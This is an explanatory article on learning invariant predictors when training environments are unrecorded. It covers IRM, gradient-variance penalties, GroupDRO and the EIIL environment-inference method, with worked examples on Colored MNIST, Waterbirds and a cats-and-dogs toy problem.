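# Learning invariant predictors when the training environments are unobserved

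## Spurious correlations, environments and invariant prediction

Invariant learning is a branch of machine learning that studies how to train models that keep working when the data change. A training set usually mixes examples from several sources, such as different hospitals, cameras or years. Some patterns hold in every source and others in only a few, and a model that relies on the patterns common to all of them is more likely to predict well on data from a new source. Most methods in the field need a record of which source each example came from. Since about 2020, a smaller line of work has tried to infer this grouping from the data instead.

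The trouble begins with the ordinary way of training a model, empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Training starts from n pairs of an input x and a label y, and from a loss function ℓ that measures how wrong a prediction is. It then adjusts the model f to make the average loss small:

min over f of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This rule is sound as long as future data follow the same distribution as the training data. But the average loss falls whenever the model picks up any regularity, including an accidental one created by how people collected the data.

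*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the failure with cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most of camels show desert. A neural network can reach a low training error by labeling green images as cows and beige images as camels, but it then misclassifies a cow on a sandy beach, which a person would easily recognize. Real systems fail in the same way. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of chest X-ray classifiers that picked up correlations with the patient's age or position during the COVID-19 pandemic. They looked accurate but failed in new hospitals.

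### Environments and the out-of-distribution objective

An environment is a source of part of the data, or a condition under which it arose, with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. Two hospitals are two environments, and so are two years at one hospital if the patients or the machines changed in between. A feature of the input is invariant if its relation to the label is the same in all environments, and spurious if that relation changes between them. A spurious feature can still be a strong predictor, as green pasture is for cows in most photo collections. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine one country where 80% of the cow pictures show pasture and another where 90% do. The difference shows that the background is unreliable, but merging the two collections hides it.

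Write Rᵉ(f) for the risk of a model f in environment e, meaning its expected loss there. The goal of out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is then

min over f of max over e in E_all of Rᵉ(f)

where E_all contains every environment the model might meet, including those from which nobody has data. Nobody can compute this maximum directly. Every method in the field minimises something it can measure on the training environments, and relies on an assumption to connect that with the environments it has not seen.

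A small linear example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows how far ERM can be from this goal. Let X₁ be random noise with variance σ². Let Y equal X₁ plus independent noise, also with variance σ², and let X₂ equal Y plus independent noise with variance 1. X₁ is then a cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect. The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. A least-squares regression of Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments. A regression on X₂ alone gives σ²/(σ² + ½), which is 0.952 in the first environment and 0.976 in the second. A regression on both inputs gives X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1), or about 0.91 and 0.95, and X₁ a weight of only 1/(σ² + 1).

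X₂ tracks Y much more closely than X₁ does, so ERM on the pooled data puts almost all its weight on the effect, X₂. Suppose a new environment sets X₂ to a million regardless of Y. Every predictor that puts any weight on X₂ then has a very large error, and because X₂ could be set to any value, the predictor's worst-case risk is unbounded. Only the predictor that outputs X₁ has finite worst-case risk.

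### The invariance condition

What sets X₁ apart in the example is that its regression coefficient does not depend on the environment. The general version of this property concerns a representation Φ(X), which is any function of the input, learned or chosen. It satisfies the invariance condition if

E[Y | Φ(X) = h, e] = E[Y | Φ(X) = h, e′]

for every pair of environments e and e′ and every value h that occurs in both. In words: once Φ(X) is known, the expected label is the same everywhere. For squared error and for cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, the best possible prediction from Φ(X) is exactly this conditional expectation. The condition therefore amounts to saying that one classifier on top of Φ is optimal in all environments at once.

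*When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?* (Koyama and Yamaguchi, 2020) uses a stricter condition, which requires the whole conditional distribution of the label to stay the same across environments. In the linear example, X₁ passes the weaker test but fails this one because the noise around Y grows with σ².

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021) note in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* that a representation mapping every input to the same value may satisfy the invariance condition, even though it is useless for prediction. Many representations can satisfy the condition (together they form the invariance set), so a method has to look for a predictive one among them.

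The idea comes from causal inference. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from a known property of causal models: the distribution of a target variable given all its direct causes does not change when someone intervenes on other variables, as long as no one intervenes on the target itself. The paper's procedure tests, for each subset of the variables, whether the regression of the target on that subset is the same in all environments. It returns the variables that appear in every subset that passes. With probability at least 1 − α, where α is the significance level of the tests, the returned set contains no false causes, though it may well be empty. With a single environment, the empty subset passes trivially, so the procedure identifies no causes.

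Searching over subsets of variables does not transfer easily to images. The number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of variables, and individual pixels are not sensible candidates for causes. Peters and colleagues also assume that the noise in the target has the same distribution in every environment, which rules out the linear example above. Arjovsky and colleagues kept the invariance principle but replaced the search with a learned representation.

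Whether an invariant predictor solves the worst-case problem depends on which environments count as possible. Koyama and Yamaguchi prove that it does under the controllability condition. This requires every environment in the set to have a modified version, also in the set, where once the invariant feature is known, the rest of the input adds no information about the label. Their example is a photograph of a dog on grass. A photographer could reproduce the same wind and lighting in a studio with a green screen, and in that picture only the animal is informative. If the set contains only animals in their natural habitats, no such studio picture exists, the background always helps, and a predictor that ignores it is not optimal. Discarding the background therefore makes sense only if the predictor is expected to meet environments where the background is misleading.

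### Three training objectives that use environment labels

The methods that infer environments mostly hand them on to an existing objective, one designed for data with environment labels. Three such objectives recur.

**Invariant risk minimisation (IRM).** In its ideal form IRM minimises the summed risk over the training environments, subject to the constraint that the classifier on top of Φ is optimal in each of them. Every constraint contains an optimisation problem of its own, which makes this version very hard to solve. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical substitute, IRMv1:

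min over Φ of Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖ ∂Rᵉ(w·Φ)/∂w at w = 1 ‖² ]

Here Φ outputs the prediction, and w is a dummy classifier, a single number fixed at 1. The derivative measures whether scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would lower the risk in environment e. If it is zero in every environment, such a rescaling helps in none of them. λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to ordinary accuracy.

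For squared error, the derivative equals 2·E[Φ(X)(Φ(X) − Y)]. In the linear example, it is zero for Φ(X) = X₁ whatever σ² is. For Φ(X) = a·X₂, it is zero only when a = σ²/(σ² + ½) or in the useless case a = 0. Since σ²/(σ² + ½) differs between the two environments, no nonzero a makes the penalty zero in both.

A more obvious penalty would be the distance between the shared classifier and the best classifier for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues tried it on the same example and found that the distance jumps at the invariant solution and shrinks towards zero as the representation puts ever more weight on X₂. Gradient-based training therefore cannot use this distance, whereas the IRMv1 penalty is smooth at the invariant solution.

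The theory behind IRM covers linear problems and requires more environments as the number of input dimensions grows. Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a nonlinear counterpart. Creager and colleagues cite later work by Rosenfeld and others in which the IRMv1 penalty has several optima, not all of them invariant, on some nonlinear problems. They also cite a benchmark study in which IRM did not consistently beat ERM.

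**The gradient-variance penalty.** Koyama and Yamaguchi compare the environments through their gradients instead. Let θ be the parameters of the model and Lᵉ(θ) its loss in environment e. The gradient ∇Lᵉ(θ) gives the direction in which the loss in that environment changes fastest. If the environments disagree about it, the model is using something that works differently in each. The penalty is the variance of the gradient across environments, summed over all the parameters. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, use it in this simple form:

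min over θ of meanₑ[ Lᵉ(θ) ] + λ · trace( Varₑ[ ∇Lᵉ(θ) ] )

The original objective differs only in that it evaluates L, the loss averaged over environments, after a gradient step of size α, at θ − α∇L(θ). Koyama and Yamaguchi give a linear example with Y = X₁ + noise and X₂ = εY + noise, where ε varies between environments and X₁ and all the noise terms have variance 1. The variance of the gradients vanishes only at the weights (2, 0), which remove the spurious input X₂ but give X₁ twice the correct weight. A gradient step with α = 0.5 brings that weight back to 1. The simple form lacks this correction, but it can work without it in the feature-selection setting of Liu and colleagues, because an input that the model has switched off contributes no gradient. With X₂ off, the penalty is zero for any weight on X₁, so minimizing the average loss gives the correct weight.

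Small batches of data give noisy gradients, and the noise looks like disagreement between environments. Koyama and Yamaguchi could train a good invariant predictor only when they used the full dataset at every step, which they say kept them from using larger image datasets such as CIFAR10 and ImageNet.

**GroupDRO.** The name stands for group distributionally robust optimisation, and the version in common use comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. It contains no invariance penalty. It minimises the loss of whichever labelled group currently fares worst:

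min over θ of max over g of E[ ℓ(θ; (x, y)) | group g ]

In the experiments, a group is a combination of a label and a spurious attribute, such as "waterbird on land", so it is finer than an environment defined by the background alone. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of groups with high loss. It then scales each update to the model's parameters by the weight of the example's group. The algorithm needs to know each example's group only during training.

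Large neural networks can fit every training example perfectly. The loss is then close to zero in all groups, so the maximum group loss is no more informative than the average. Sagawa and colleagues found that GroupDRO reliably improves results only with strong regularisation, meaning a heavy penalty on large parameters or stopping training early, so that the model cannot fit every example and has to trade one group's loss against another's.

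GroupDRO protects only against new mixtures of the groups in the training data, which is the main objection to it in invariant learning. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under regularity conditions, the solution of a worst-case objective over the training environments is a stationary point of some weighted average of their risks. In their linear example, minimizing any weighted average of the risks at σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 still gives a predictor that relies mainly on X₂. The objection is much weaker when each group is a combination of label and spurious attribute, because a model that relies on the attribute then does badly in at least one of the groups included in the objective.

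### Colored MNIST and Waterbirds

Two artificial datasets appear in nearly every paper on the subject. Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The construction runs as follows:

1. Give the image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25 to obtain the final label.
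3. Draw a colour code by flipping the final label with a probability that depends on the environment: 0.1 and 0.2 in the two training environments, 0.9 in the test environment.
4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

The shape of the digit thus agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment. Colour agrees with the label 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments, but 10% of the time at test. Because colour is the better predictor throughout the training data, minimising training error leads ERM to rely on it, and ERM then fails at test. Arjovsky and colleagues report the following accuracies, in per cent.

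| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible invariant model | 75 | 75 |

IRM has lower training accuracy than ERM but much higher test accuracy, though not quite as high as that of a model that never sees colour. When Koyama and Yamaguchi repeated the experiment, accuracy in the worst environment was 17.2% for ERM, 59.2% for IRM and 62.0% for their gradient-variance method.

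Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs in one dataset and pasting them onto backgrounds from another, with ocean or lake for water and bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each class appears on its matching background. The smallest group is waterbirds on land, with 56 of the 4,795 training images. (Pezeshki and colleagues swap the two classes in their description and name landbirds on water as the smallest group.) *ExMap* (2024), which also uses the dataset, lists the counts for all four groups.

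| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

In the validation and test sets, each class appears equally often on both backgrounds. The usual metric is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups. An ERM model had an average accuracy of 97.3%, weighted by the group sizes in training, and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. GroupDRO with the same default settings reached 76.9% on the worst group. With a parameter penalty ten thousand times the default, GroupDRO reached 84.6%, while ERM dropped to 21.3%. A further adjustment that gives small groups extra weight raised GroupDRO to 90.5%.

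Colored MNIST and Waterbirds pose different problems, so a method can do well on one and help little on the other. In Colored MNIST, label noise makes the invariant feature less predictive than colour on the training data, and the correlation between colour and label reverses at test time. In Waterbirds, the bird fully determines the label, and every combination of bird and background in the test set also occurs in training, though some are very rare. A harder version of Waterbirds removes the rare combinations, so bird and background agree in 100% of the training images. *AIM* (2025) describes both versions as commonly used.

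### Why environment labels are missing

All three objectives assume that somebody recorded the right environments or groups, but often nobody did. Standard practice even destroys this information. The handwriting data behind MNIST came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled it so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the shuffle removed the evidence of which patterns are stable from one writer to the next. According to Liu and colleagues, the makers of large modern datasets also frequently merge several sources without recording which source each example came from.

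Collecting environment labels afterwards is expensive, and privacy rules sometimes forbid it. There may also be too many candidate labels. A medical image can come with a device number, a hospital and a department, and Creager and colleagues note that it is unclear which of these should define the environments. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, add that the definition of an environment can be implicit, so annotators would not know what to mark. Pezeshki and colleagues doubt that a single correct set of labels exists, because different models rely on different spurious patterns, some of which people may not be able to see, and labels that suit one algorithm may not suit another.

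The labels do not have to be perfect, though. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the spurious attribute was gender. They replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and four irrelevant attributes. GroupDRO still reached 78.9% on the worst of the original groups, compared with 86.7% when it had the gender label and 37.8% for ERM.

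Environment labels that are accurate but too coarse can do more damage. Liu and colleagues give a toy example with photographs of cats and dogs, where each picture has a background (grass or water) and a photographer's signature (Irma or Eric). In both recorded environments, 90% of the cats are in water and 90% of the dogs are on grass. But 90% of the cats have Irma's signature in one environment, and 90% have Eric's in the other. Comparing the two environments shows that the signature is spurious, but an invariant learner would keep the background because its correlation with the animal is the same in both. Yet each environment is a mixture, with 90% of its pictures from a source where cats are always in water and 10% from a source where they are always on grass. Dividing the pictures by source would show that the background is spurious too, but nobody recorded that division.

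## Which ways of dividing the data help

As the cat and dog photographs show, some ways of dividing the data are more informative than others, and a bad one can even make a reliable feature look unreliable. Two definitions make this difference precise.

### The invariance set and the maximal invariant predictor

Let E be the environment an example came from, treated as a random variable. The invariance set of a collection of environments 𝓔 contains every representation that leaves E with nothing to add about the label:

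Inv(𝓔) = { Φ : Y ⊥ E | Φ(X) } = { Φ : H(Y | Φ(X)) = H(Y | Φ(X), E) }

Here ⊥ means independence, and H is entropy, the average uncertainty about the label for someone who knows the quantities after the bar. Since a representation that ignores the input can pass this test, the maximal invariant predictor is the member of the set that carries most information about the label:

max over Φ in Inv(𝓔) of I(Y; Φ(X)), where I(Y; Φ(X)) = H(Y) − H(Y | Φ(X))

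The name comes from Koyama and Yamaguchi. *Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) had already used the same objective to find the passage of a text that justifies a prediction. Its example is predicting a beer review's score for smell. The passage about smell determines the score, the overall verdict follows from the score, and the passage about taste is correlated with both. In the paper's numerical version, the smell passage, the verdict and the taste passage each agree with the score 90% of the time, so a single environment gives no reason to prefer the smell passage.

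A second environment, such as another brand of beer, differs only in that 60% of the smell passages are positive instead of 50%. The probability of a positive score given a positive smell passage is still 0.9. Given a positive overall verdict, it rises to about 0.926, and given a positive taste passage, to about 0.912. These small shifts are enough in principle to rule out the verdict and the taste passage, though a small sample could easily hide them.

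Liu and colleagues prove that the maximal invariant predictor for all possible environments solves the worst-case problem of OOD generalisation. They assume that part of the input, Φ*, determines the label in the same way everywhere, up to independent noise, and that the relation between the label and the rest of the input, Ψ*, can change arbitrarily. They can therefore pair any environment with one where Ψ* is uninformative, like the green-screen studio in Koyama and Yamaguchi's example.

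A learner sees only the training environments, however. A representation that is invariant across all possible environments is also invariant across any selection of them, so

Inv(𝓔_all) ⊆ Inv(𝓔_train)

The larger set also contains representations that just happen to look stable in the training data. A learner that picks the most informative representation in the set may well pick one of these, because spurious features are often strong predictors. Adding environments can remove some of these extra representations but never introduces new ones. Peters and colleagues similarly show for causal discovery that adding an environment never shrinks the set of causes their method can identify.

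The set of possible environments can also be too large. Koyama and Yamaguchi imagine a set that includes complete darkness, where every photograph is black. Even the animal's appearance then has no stable relation to the label, and the worst-case problem has no reasonable solution.

### The cats and dogs in detail

In the toy example of Liu and colleagues, the two recorded training environments, e₅ and e₆, mix four pure sources, e₁ to e₄.

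| Environment | Cats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ | water, Irma | grass, Eric |
| e₂ | grass, Eric | water, Irma |
| e₃ | water, Eric | grass, Irma |
| e₄ | grass, Irma | water, Eric |
| e₅ | 90% from e₁, 10% from e₂ | same mixture |
| e₆ | 90% from e₃, 10% from e₄ | same mixture |

With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the chance that a picture shows a cat is as follows.

| What the picture contains | e₅ | e₆ | e₁ | e₂ | e₃ | e₄ |
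|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Irma's signature | 90% | 10% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Comparing e₅ with e₆ rules out only Irma's signature. Splitting e₅ into e₁ and e₂ would rule out both the signature and water, since each indicates "cat" in e₁ and "dog" in e₂.

As the example stands, the surviving background does no harm. The animal predicts the label perfectly, so a predictor gains nothing by looking at the background as well. The picture changes if the labels are noisy, as in Colored MNIST. Suppose that the animal in the photograph agrees with the recorded label only 75% of the time, and that background and signature follow the recorded label. The maximal invariant predictor for e₅ and e₆ now uses both animal and background. When the two disagree, the background is right with probability

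(0.9 × 0.25) / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.75

so the best guess always follows the background. It is right 90% of the time in both training environments, 100% in e₁ and e₃, and 0% in e₂ and e₄. A predictor that uses only the animal is right 75% of the time everywhere, but nothing in the comparison of e₅ with e₆ favours it.

The signature can also re-enter the predictor when the learner combines it with the background. In e₅, water always appears with Irma's signature and grass with Eric's. In e₆ the pairing is reversed, so the two features together reveal the environment. Patel (2026) points out in *What Environment Invariance Identifies* that invariance is meaningful only where environments overlap. No combination of background and signature occurs in both e₅ and e₆, so the pair satisfies invariance trivially. This is harmless here, because a picture with a water background has a 90%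 chance of showing a cat under either signature. In general, though, a learner can accept features that reveal the environment without comparing them across environments.

### When another environment helps

Suppose a third collection has new photographers and cameras, but 90% of its cats are again in water. Animal and background together still predict the label as before, so the learner keeps the same predictor. Liu and colleagues state the general rule that the invariance set stays the same if the distribution of the label given the current maximal invariant predictor is the same in the new environment as in the old ones. A new environment can therefore remove a spurious feature only if it changes this distribution.

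Taken literally, this theorem is slightly too strong, because less informative members of the set can still drop out. In the beer example, a predictor based on the smell passage works equally well for both brands, but the share of positive scores rises from 50% to 58%, so a representation that ignores the review is no longer invariant. The maximal predictor is unaffected, because it still passes the test and a new environment can only remove other members of the set.

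Patel identifies which sets of variables remain invariant when the environments vary enough, for causal models in which no environment changes the mechanism that produces the label. These are exactly the sets that contain all direct causes of the label and none of its direct or indirect effects. The environments must vary in two ways, and they can vary in one without the other. Each set that includes an effect must fail to be invariant across some pair of environments, and so must each set that omits a direct cause.

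When a learner selects the most informative invariant set, variation that exposes effects matters more than variation that exposes missing causes. The learner will usually keep an effect that the environments fail to expose, because it improves prediction. If the environments fail to expose a set that omits a cause, the learner still selects the complete set of causes, which is at least as informative.

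### Parts that are too alike, and parts that depend on the label

Two random halves of the pooled photographs have the same distribution, so every representation is invariant across them, and an invariant learner given this division has no more information than ERM. Many divisions are more informative than this but still don't separate the data cleanly. The two training environments of Colored MNIST reveal that colour is not invariant, but they differ by only ten percentage points in how often colour matches the label. Peters and colleagues note that more environments, and stronger differences between them, leave fewer candidate models. They also note that merging environments gives the tests more statistical power, so dividing the data more finely weakens the tests.

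It would be a mistake to conclude that the parts should differ as much as possible. Put all the pictures labelled "cat" in one part and all those labelled "dog" in the other. Water now means "cat" with certainty in one part and never in the other, so the background looks as unstable as it possibly could. With noisy labels, so does the animal: a picture that looks like a cat is always labelled "cat" in one part and always "dog" in the other. (With perfect labels the animal would pass, but only because no cat appears in the dog part and there is nothing to compare.)

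A division that depends less strongly on the label also does damage. If one part receives 90% of the pictures labelled "cat" and 10% of those labelled "dog", a picture that looks like a cat has a 96% chance of the label "cat" there and a 25% chance in the other part. The chances differ because the division has changed the proportions of the labels, which changes how likely each label is given any feature, even though the animal's appearance is no less reliable than before.

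Creager and colleagues show that, with two classes, splitting the examples by label violates the invariance condition as much as possible. An algorithm that looks only for instability may therefore choose this split. The same problem affects Liu and colleagues' goal of generating environments with the smallest possible invariance set. A smaller set is better only if every part of the split is an environment that could really occur, with the usual relation between Φ* and the label. A part in which every animal is labeled "cat", whatever it looks like, does not meet this condition.

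EDNIL, a method by Huang and colleagues, infers environments with a neural network and penalizes dependence between those environments and the label. They tested the effect of removing this penalty on the task of predicting from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They resampled the data so that 90% of the men and 10% of the women in the training set had high incomes, and reversed these proportions in the hardest test set. Accuracy on that test set was 77.5% with the penalty. Without it, the inferred environments followed the label and accuracy fell to 41.3%, close to ERM's 40.7%. A plausible explanation is that when every feature looks unstable, the invariance penalty doesn't help the learner choose which features to drop, so it relies on whichever predict best.

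Peters and colleagues say that data may be split on a recorded variable only if that variable is neither the label nor anything the label influences, directly or indirectly. The year a patient came to hospital may qualify, but the ward doctors sent the patient to after the diagnosis does not. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) formalize the two requirements that a split keep invariant features stable and make spurious ones unstable. They prove that splitting on the label violates the first requirement.

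### Why the true sources need not be the best division

Dividing the data by source usually meets the requirement to keep invariant features stable, but it may do little to expose the spurious ones. An artificial division can do better. In the noisy version of the cats and dogs example, we can merge e₅ and e₆ in equal amounts and divide the pictures by whether the background agrees with the label, counting cats in water and dogs on grass as agreement. This puts e₁ and e₃ in one part and e₂ and e₄ in the other. The table compares this division with others of the same pictures. Each cell gives the chance of the label "cat" in the two parts.

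| Division | Picture in water | Animal looks like a cat |
|---|---|---|
| Random halves | 90% / 90% | 75% / 75% |
| Recorded collections, e₅ and e₆ | 90% / 90% | 75% / 75% |
| Background agrees with label, or not | 100% / 0% | 75% / 75% |
| Label is "cat", or "dog" | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Animal agrees with label, or not | 90% / 90% | 100% / 0% |

Sorting by whether the background agrees with the label reverses the relationship between background and label from one part to the other, while the relationship between animal and label stays the same. The signature is uninformative in the merged data, so a model trained on that data has no reason to use it. Computing the agreement requires the label, but the resulting parts are independent of the label because 90% of the cats and 90% of the dogs fall in the agreeing part. The same is true of the Waterbirds dataset, where waterbirds make up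 about 23% of both parts.

Creager and colleagues prove that the original environments of Colored MNIST are not the most informative ones for learning to ignore colour. The rate at which colour agrees with the label differs by ten percentage points between the original environments, but by a hundred when examples are sorted by whether the two agree. The same paper reports that IRM reached higher test accuracy with environments inferred from the data than with the original ones. Huang and colleagues gave IRM the ideal division by agreement on a version of the dataset with 20% label noise, which limits the best invariant model to 80% accuracy. IRM scored 77.8% when colour agreed with the label 90% of the time and 75.2% when it agreed only 10% of the time. ERM's accuracy fell from 88.4% to 21.7% between the same two conditions.

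The evidence from Liu and colleagues is harder to interpret. In a simulation where the label influences a spurious input, HRM had a prediction error of 0.320 in the most distant test environment, compared with 0.392 for IRM with the true environment labels. With five spurious inputs, the errors were 0.335 for HRM and 0.504 for IRM. But HRM also uses a different invariance penalty and selects features, so its division of the data may explain only part of the gap. In their conference slides, Liu and colleagues call the learned environments "even better than the ground truth environments", based on a measure of how much the environments differ. A high score on that measure doesn't show that a division is useful, since dividing the data by label would also produce parts that differ greatly.

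In the last row of the table, the data are sorted by whether the animal agrees with the label. This makes the animal look unstable and the background reliable, so an invariant learner would discard the wrong feature. Both parts contain equal numbers of cats and dogs, so a penalty on dependence between environment and label would not prevent this. To base the division on the background rather than the animal, an algorithm needs some other indication of which feature is spurious.

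## Inferring environments from a biased model's mistakes

The mistakes of an ordinarily trained model can indicate how to divide the data into environments. An ERM model trained on Colored MNIST classifies digits by colour, so it mostly misclassifies digits whose colour disagrees with the label. On Waterbirds, its accuracy is lowest for birds on the wrong background. Separating the examples such a model gets right from those it gets wrong roughly divides the data by whether the spurious feature agrees with the label, without anyone having to identify that feature. This works only if the model relies on the spurious feature.

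### How EIIL works

EIIL, the method of Creager and colleagues, has three steps:

1. Train a reference model Φ̃, usually by ERM on the pooled data, and freeze it.
2. Search for the division of the data into two environments under which Φ̃ violates invariance most.
3. Train a new model from scratch on these environments, with an invariant learner such as IRM or with GroupDRO.

The second step is IRMv1 in reverse. IRMv1 takes the environments as given and changes the model to make the penalty small, whereas EIIL keeps the model fixed and changes the environments to make the penalty large. There are far too many possible divisions to try one by one, so the method gives each example i a probability qᵢ(e) of belonging to environment e. With N examples, the risk in an environment becomes

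R̃ᵉ(Φ̃, q) = (1/N) Σᵢ qᵢ(e) ℓ(Φ̃(xᵢ), yᵢ)

and the search solves

max over q of Σₑ ‖ ∂R̃ᵉ(w·Φ̃, q)/∂w at w = 1 ‖

As in IRMv1, w is a dummy classifier fixed at 1. The objective is differentiable in q, so gradient ascent can optimise it. After optimisation, each example goes into one of the two environments at random, according to its probabilities.

The search adds little computing time on large problems because it uses only the frozen model's outputs and one probability per example. On Waterbirds, the whole procedure took Creager and colleagues 4.74 hours, compared with 4.72 hours for GroupDRO alone. They also tried alternating between updating the model and updating the environments, but found no benefit.

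Their Proposition 1 describes the ideal case. Let the label y and the spurious feature z both be 0 or 1, and measure the violation of invariance by the average difference between the two environments in the expected label, given the reference model's output. If the reference model predicts from z alone, dividing the examples by whether y = z gives the maximum difference, which is 1. Among examples with z = 1, the label is always 1 where y = z and always 0 where y ≠ z. Among examples with z = 0, these labels are reversed. The proposition gives no guarantee for a reference model that uses a mixture of spurious and invariant features.

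### A worked example with colour

Suppose a reference model for Colored MNIST uses only colour and is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the actual frequencies. Colour agrees with the label for 85% of the pooled training images, and the two labels are equally common, so the model gives a red digit an 85% chance of label 1 and a green digit a 15% chance. Its raw output s, before conversion to a probability, is ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73 for red and −1.73 for green.

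For cross-entropy, the derivative of an example's loss with respect to w takes only two values and equals (ŷ − y)·s, where ŷ is the predicted probability of label 1.

| Colour | Label | ŷ | Does colour match the label? | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0.85 | yes | −0.26 |
| Green | 0 | 0.15 | yes | −0.26 |
| Red | 0 | 0.85 | no | +1.47 |
| Green | 1 | 0.15 | no | +1.47 |

A negative derivative means that the loss would fall if the model were more confident, and a positive one means that it would fall if the model were less confident. The derivatives cancel over the whole dataset, since 0.85 × (−0.26) + 0.15 × 1.47 ≈ 0, so the sums for the two environments are equal and opposite however the examples are divided. These sums are largest in magnitude when one environment contains all the examples with a negative derivative and the other contains all those with a positive one.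 EIIL's objective is therefore greatest when the examples are divided by whether colour matches the label, which is the division we want.

About 42,500 of the 50,000 training images go into the matching part and 7,500 into the other. Colour predicts the label perfectly in the first part and is always wrong in the second. Because the label noise and colour noise are independent, shape still agrees with the label for 75% of the images in each part.

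### The binning shortcut and the split by label

Creager and colleagues also propose a faster version of the search. It bins the examples by the reference model's output. Within each bin, it puts the examples with label 1 into one environment and those with label 0 into the other, which makes the expected labels as different as possible.

The shortcut doesn't determine which environment receives label 1 in each bin. The colour-only model has just two bins, red and green. If label 1 goes into the first environment in both bins, the environments are split by label, which makes every feature look unstable. If it goes into the first environment for red digits and the second for green ones, they are split by whether colour matches the label. The binned objective gives both splits the highest possible score, so maximising it doesn't favour the useful second split over the harmful first one.

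The IRMv1 derivative can distinguish a split by label from a split by colour match. Among the images with label 1, 85% are red and have a derivative of −0.26, and 15% are green and have a derivative of +1.47. These average to zero, and the same holds for label 0, so EIIL's original objective is zero for the split by label, compared with 0.44 for the split by colour match. This is because w can only make all predictions more or less confident. If every label in an environment is 1, shifting the predictions towards 1 would help, but rescaling them does not.

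This contradicts an argument in the appendix of the EIIL paper that the split by label also maximises the IRMv1 penalty. The derivation there squares the derivative for each bin and then adds the results, whereas the actual penalty adds the derivatives before squaring, so the red and green bins can cancel. The protection relies on a calibrated model and on colour matching both labels equally often, and it would disappear if the dummy classifier could also add a constant.

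In practice, the binned version often just separates the reference model's errors from its correct predictions, with one environment for each. Creager and colleagues report this split for a confident reference model, whose predictions fill only two bins. On Colored MNIST, it gave a test accuracy of 69.0%, about the same as the gradient search.

### EIIL's results

Creager and colleagues tested EIIL on four datasets. For Colored MNIST and Adult-Confounded, the table gives accuracy (in per cent) on a test set where the spurious correlation is reversed. For the other two, it gives worst-group accuracy.

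| Dataset | ERM | EIIL | Method with environment or group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 13.8 | 68.4 | 65.5 (IRM) |
| Waterbirds | 60.3 | 78.7 | 84.6 (GroupDRO) |
| CivilComments | 61.6 | 67.0 | 69.8 (GroupDRO) |
| Adult-Confounded | 31.1 | 78.8 | – |

On Colored MNIST, EIIL's 2.9-point lead over IRM is about the size of the variation between runs, but its gain over ERM is clear. On Waterbirds, EIIL put most of the landbirds on water and waterbirds on land in the same inferred environment. Training GroupDRO on the two inferred environments raised worst-group accuracy by 18 points and lowered average accuracy by only 0.4 points.

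The CivilComments result is weaker evidence than it looks. The task is to recognise toxic online comments, and the groups depend on which demographic identities a comment mentions. Creager and colleagues chose the reference model by how well the final model did on validation data with group labels. This selected a constant classifier, which gives every comment the same label. Its mistakes are all the comments of the other class, so GroupDRO received the class labels as environments. The improvement over ERM therefore comes from balancing the classes and is not evidence that the method can find hidden environments. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) also note in *Just Train Twice* that balancing the labels is enough to match GroupDRO on this dataset.

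Adult-Confounded uses the same census task as Huang and colleagues. In training, 94% of the men and 6% of the women have high incomes, and the test set reverses these figures. A further experiment separated the effect of IRM's invariance penalty from the effect of its weighting. IRM weights both inferred environments equally, so examples in the smaller one count for more. Accuracy was 69.2% with this weighting alone and 79.8% with the penalty added, slightly above the main result. Most of the improvement over ERM therefore came from the weighting. With random environments, accuracy was 17.6%, worse than ERM.

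### What happens when the reference model is right

The dependence on a biased reference model is clearest when Creager and colleagues vary the label noise in Colored MNIST. Colour agrees with the recorded label for 85% of the training images at every noise level, but when the noise is low enough, shape predicts the label better than colour does, and ERM learns shape.

- With more than 20% noise, EIIL did as well as IRM with the original environments, or better.
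- Between 10% and 20%, it did worse than IRM but better than ERM.
- Below 10%, ERM did well on its own and EIIL failed.

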